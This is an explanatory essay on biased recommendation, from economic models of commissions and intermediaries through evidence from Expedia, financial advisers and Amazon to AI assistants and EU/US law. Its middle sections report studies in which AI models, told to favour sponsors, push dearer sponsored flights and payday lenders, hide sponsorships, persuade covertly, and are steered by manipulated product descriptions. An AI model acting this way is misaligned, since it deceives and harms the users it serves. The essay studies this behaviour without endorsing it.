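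If the portal sends shoppers straight to their favourite store, the trip is worth 8 to them and 80 percent use the portal, which earns 0.8 per potential shopper. If it sends them through another store first, the trip is worth 6 and only 60 percent use the portal, but each makes two visits, so it earns 1.2. If shoppers valued their time more, with the time each visit takes worth 4 to them, the portal would earn more from the direct route (0.6) than from the detour (0.4).

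Hagiu and Jullien also find that an intermediary may divert shoppers to influence stores' prices. The order in which shoppers visit stores affects which customers each store gets, and therefore what prices it sets.

### Commissions, and bias that does no harm

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who cares about giving suitable advice but also takes commissions from competing suppliers. Suppose exactly one of two products, A and B, suits the customer, and recommending it is worth 10 to the adviser, whether out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit. If A's commission is 2 higher than B's, the adviser recommends A whenever it has at least a 40 percent chance of being suitable. If the commissions are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and the advice is unbiased, though customers may still pay for both commissions through higher prices.

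Some bias can be efficient. Suppose A costs 2 less to supply than B, and a suitable product is worth 10 to the customer. Recommending A whenever it has at least a 40 percent chance of suiting the customer then maximises the total gain to everyone involved, because A's lower supply cost makes up for a slightly lower chance of suiting. Whether customers share this gain depends on prices. Inderst and Ottaviani show that, for reasons like this, capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can reduce welfare.

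A biased recommender also affects what sellers offer. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) find that the effect depends on whether sellers' and consumers' payoffs conflict or align. They conflict when sellers compete on price. A hotel that always comes first on a booking site can charge more and still fill its rooms, so the bias harms guests.

Payoffs are congruent when the seller earns more from a customer by offering something better. For example, two news apps are free and earn money from advertising. An improvement would cost either publisher 60 and earn it an extra 1 per reader, because readers would use the app more. If a neutral recommender sends 50 readers to each app, neither publisher would recover the cost of improving. If a biased one sends 80 readers to its favourite, that app's publisher would profit from improving it, and those 80 readers would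 get a better app. De Cornière and Taylor find that bias can make consumers better off in such cases, and that the right policy also depends on whether payoffs are congruent.

### Evidence from human markets

The effect of a ranking is hard to measure because good products tend to be near the top anyway. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from an experiment in which Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. Hotels in higher positions got more clicks, but once a user had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. Ursu estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92, less than earlier studies without randomised rankings had found.

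These users behaved like the shopper who took the 6. They seem to have missed good hotels because they never looked at them, not because they read a low position as a sign of poor quality. If they had read it that way, position would probably also have affected whether they booked a hotel after clicking on it.

Financial advisers influence clients more directly. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors, posing as clients, on almost 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some of the portfolios they presented were invested in assets with high recent returns, while others held cheap, well-diversified index funds. The advisers tended to encourage chasing returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients with the index funds. They recommended actively managed funds in about half of the visits and index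 funds in fewer than one in ten.

The advice matched the advisers' financial interests, but commissions may not have caused it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers also chose expensive, actively managed funds and chased returns with their own money. If advisers sincerely believe in bad products, removing their commissions alone won't improve their advice.

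Amazon has a different conflict of interest because it sells its own brands alongside those of other companies. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of consumers saw when they searched. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable characteristics. This advantage was 30 to 60 percent as large as that of sponsored products.

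Amazon says that its search results don't favour its own brands and that it ranks products by what customers are likely to want. The study can't fully rule this out, because Amazon may have information about its products that the study lacked, such as how often customers return them. The higher ranking harms shoppers only if it pushes down a product that would have been better for them.

### What the providers of AI assistants say

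A search page lists alternatives to its top result, even if few people scroll down to them, but an AI assistant can recommend a single product and leave the user to ask about others.

*Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google introduced ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. ChatGPT's advertising pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

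When OpenAI announced the pilot in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately, with clear labels. Anthropic said the following month that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its responses. If OpenAI keeps to its policy, its advertisements are more like a banner beside an article than a commission for the article's author. But users can't easily check this, because they don't see the instructions a company gives its model. Other companies, such as travel sites, can build assistants on the same models and give them their own instructions.

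### Models told to favour a sponsor

Several tests measure how models respond when an operator instructs them to promote a sponsor. The results don't show what ChatGPT or any other product does today.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one at $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

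In another test, the user asked to book a specific flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, often without labeling it as sponsored.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
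| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of the models tested, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often and also disclosed sponsorship least often. It almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, so the missing disclosures may have done less harm. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights from any model, so an audit that checked only for lies would have passed all of them.

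On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. The extra cost matters less to a rich user, which makes this difference less unfair. In a variant where the models also knew the commission, which ranged from 1 to 20 percent, most responded to the user's wealth but not consistently to the commission. Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser, by contrast, weighs the size of the commission against the harm of bad advice. The models seem to generally do what the operator suggests, although many recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

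Most models responded to an instruction to serve the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often, whichever side it was told to favour.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two of the original models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o did so 45 percent of the time, down from about 71 percent in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime.

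The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. In a first attempt at the replication, the grading model received the assistant's private reasoning along with its answers. That reasoning mentioned the sponsors, so the grader marked the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study.

The replication also tested a defence in which the user first asks for a neutral comparison table. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table puts the second item next to the first, so the user no longer has to make an extra effort to see it. But the defence helps only users who think to ask for a table, and only if the assistant includes the best alternatives.

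A comparison is less useful when every option is bad. In another test, the user said they were in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. A table comparing payday lenders would leave out what may be the user's best option, which is not to borrow from any of them.

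*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* simulated 40 cases in which an AI assistant questioned a shopper and then chose a product. With neutral questions, the assistant chose the sponsored product in the 16 cases where it was the best choice and in no others. When the questions targeted the sponsored product's strengths, the assistant chose it in 12 more cases, and the simulated shopper was worse off in all 12. Telling the assistant about the platform's commercial interest, without asking it to target its questions, changed none of the final choices.

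### Sponsored recommendations and real people

These tests measure what assistants recommend, but people may ignore bad recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant based on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

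| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that displayed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

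People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Position alone had little effect in this experiment, but persuasion by the assistant roughly tripled the share of sponsored books chosen. Assistants that hid their intentions persuaded fewer people but were harder to catch, so a sponsor worried about its reputation might prefer them.

The evidence that participants ended up worse off is weaker. After choosing, they could swap their book for one dollar, and about as many kept it in the persuasion groups as in the search group. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and participants didn't have to pay for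 them. The experiment shows that assistants can redirect choices, and redirecting people to a sponsored product that costs twice as much would harm them more.

### AI agents as shoppers

A program that shops for someone should be harder to steer with rankings, because it can read a second page with almost no effort. In the example with the 6 and the 7, the effort of looking would fall from 2 to nearly 0, and the program would take the 7. Sun expects visual persuasion to matter less when agents get product data directly from a platform. An agent can also compare offers from several platforms, so no single platform controls everything it sees.

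*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The study randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, and asked three models to choose a product for a typical person. The first two columns of the table, calculated from the study's estimates, show how often each model would choose a product in the best and worst positions if all eight were identical. Without a position effect, every figure in those columns would be 12.5 percent. The last two columns show what happens to a product with a 10 percent chance of selection when it gets a label.

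| Model | Best position | Worst position | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top left) | 4% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% | 7.9% | 42.6% |

Each model saw all eight products in a single screenshot, so the effort of looking can't explain these differences. The effects persisted when the models received a plain ranked list without images, and instructions to ignore position barely reduced them. Ursu, by contrast, found that position no longer affected hotel guests' choices once they had clicked.

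All three models chose labelled advertisements slightly less often. But advertisers usually get a better position as well, and the label may not cancel that advantage. According to the same estimates, if a product with a 10 percent chance of selection moved from the bottom row to the top and gained a "Sponsored" label, its chance would rise to about 25 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, about 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and only about 11 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

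"Overall Pick" is a recommendation from the platform, and the models trusted it without knowing how the platform awards it. If a platform gave the label to whichever product paid the highest commission, these models would be like the shopper who mistakes a biased rule for an honest one. Asking the models to prioritise price considerably reduced the label's effect.

The models also made simple mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it about 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent. They did better when the differences were larger.

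Sellers can exploit such weaknesses. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one added almost 24 points. Sun later warned that platforms and sellers might tune product data to manipulate agents.

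A placement that works on one model may not work on the next. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A platform could rerun its tests after each update, but few customers would know that their agent had changed.

Buyers and sellers may both soon use such programs. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which customers' assistants dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the best possible outcomes, but only when their search tool gave them ideal results. Performance fell sharply as the number of options grew.

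All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as quality did. A company that runs such a market could therefore steer customers by delivering one seller's messages slightly earlier, without changing any ranking that a customer or regulator can see. This simulation used synthetic customers and businesses, and the mock shop had no product pages, so neither study shows how often agents make bad purchases in real shops.

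### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why, and to describe any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data about the user's behaviour or characteristics.

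Under Article 27, users learn something about the recommender's rule, but different rules can have the same list of parameters. A shop that lists "relevance, price and commission" might use commissions only to break ties, or it might always put the highest commission first. In the example with the two items, even knowing the whole rule doesn't help, because the shopper knows that the 7 comes second and still takes the 6. A version without profiling doesn't necessarily help either, since a shop can sell the top position without any data about the user.

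The other approach is to restrict how platforms rank results. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act prohibits *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. Gatekeepers must also rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. The article doesn't ban paid placement, so a gatekeeper could still sell the first position to another company.

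In 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, under competition law that predates the Digital Markets Act. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. The Commission opened an investigation of Google Search under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, and a year later reached the preliminary view that Google was still favouring its own services. Google replied that the changes the Commission wanted would make search less useful, and that earlier changes had already reduced the free traffic airlines and hotels got from it. The businesses that gain from equal treatment may be comparison sites, which don't necessarily serve travellers better than Google does.

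Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has relied partly on commitments and private lawsuits. In June 2025, the Commission made commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible feed without profiling and to stop the apps from switching back to the default feed. The first fine under the Act, 120 million euros for X in December 2025, concerned the platform's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking.

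The United States has no equivalent federal law on rankings, but its general ban on deceptive business practices covers some of the same conduct. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. The site had claimed its rankings were objective, although companies could pay for better positions. Wu and colleagues point out that an AI assistant may violate the same ban if it hides a sponsorship.

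### Whether disclosure changes choices

These rules will protect people only if disclosure affects what they do. In the book experiment, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book when they saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, compared with 61.2 percent without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of as much as 12 percentage points, so the warning and labels may have had a modest effect.

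Sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so it wouldn't have been rational to avoid every labelled book. But the label did give participants a reason to ignore the assistant's praise for those books. If they had ignored it completely, sponsored books' share of choices would have fallen to about 20 percent. Participants identified promoted books with only 35 percent accuracy, even though those books were labelled, which suggests that many didn't connect the label with the assistant's advice.

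The wording of a disclosure may affect how well it works. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed public issues with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Labeling it "AI-generated" barely changed its influence, but disclosing that it intended to persuade them reduced it. People probably already knew that an AI had produced the text, so the disclosure of intent was more informative because it gave the text's purpose.

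But even a precise warning can fail to reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people described a personal dispute to a chatbot that was instructed to take their side. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make up with the other person. Neither experiment involved a purchase. People may be more careful when they are spending money, or less careful when they are only choosing a cheap book.
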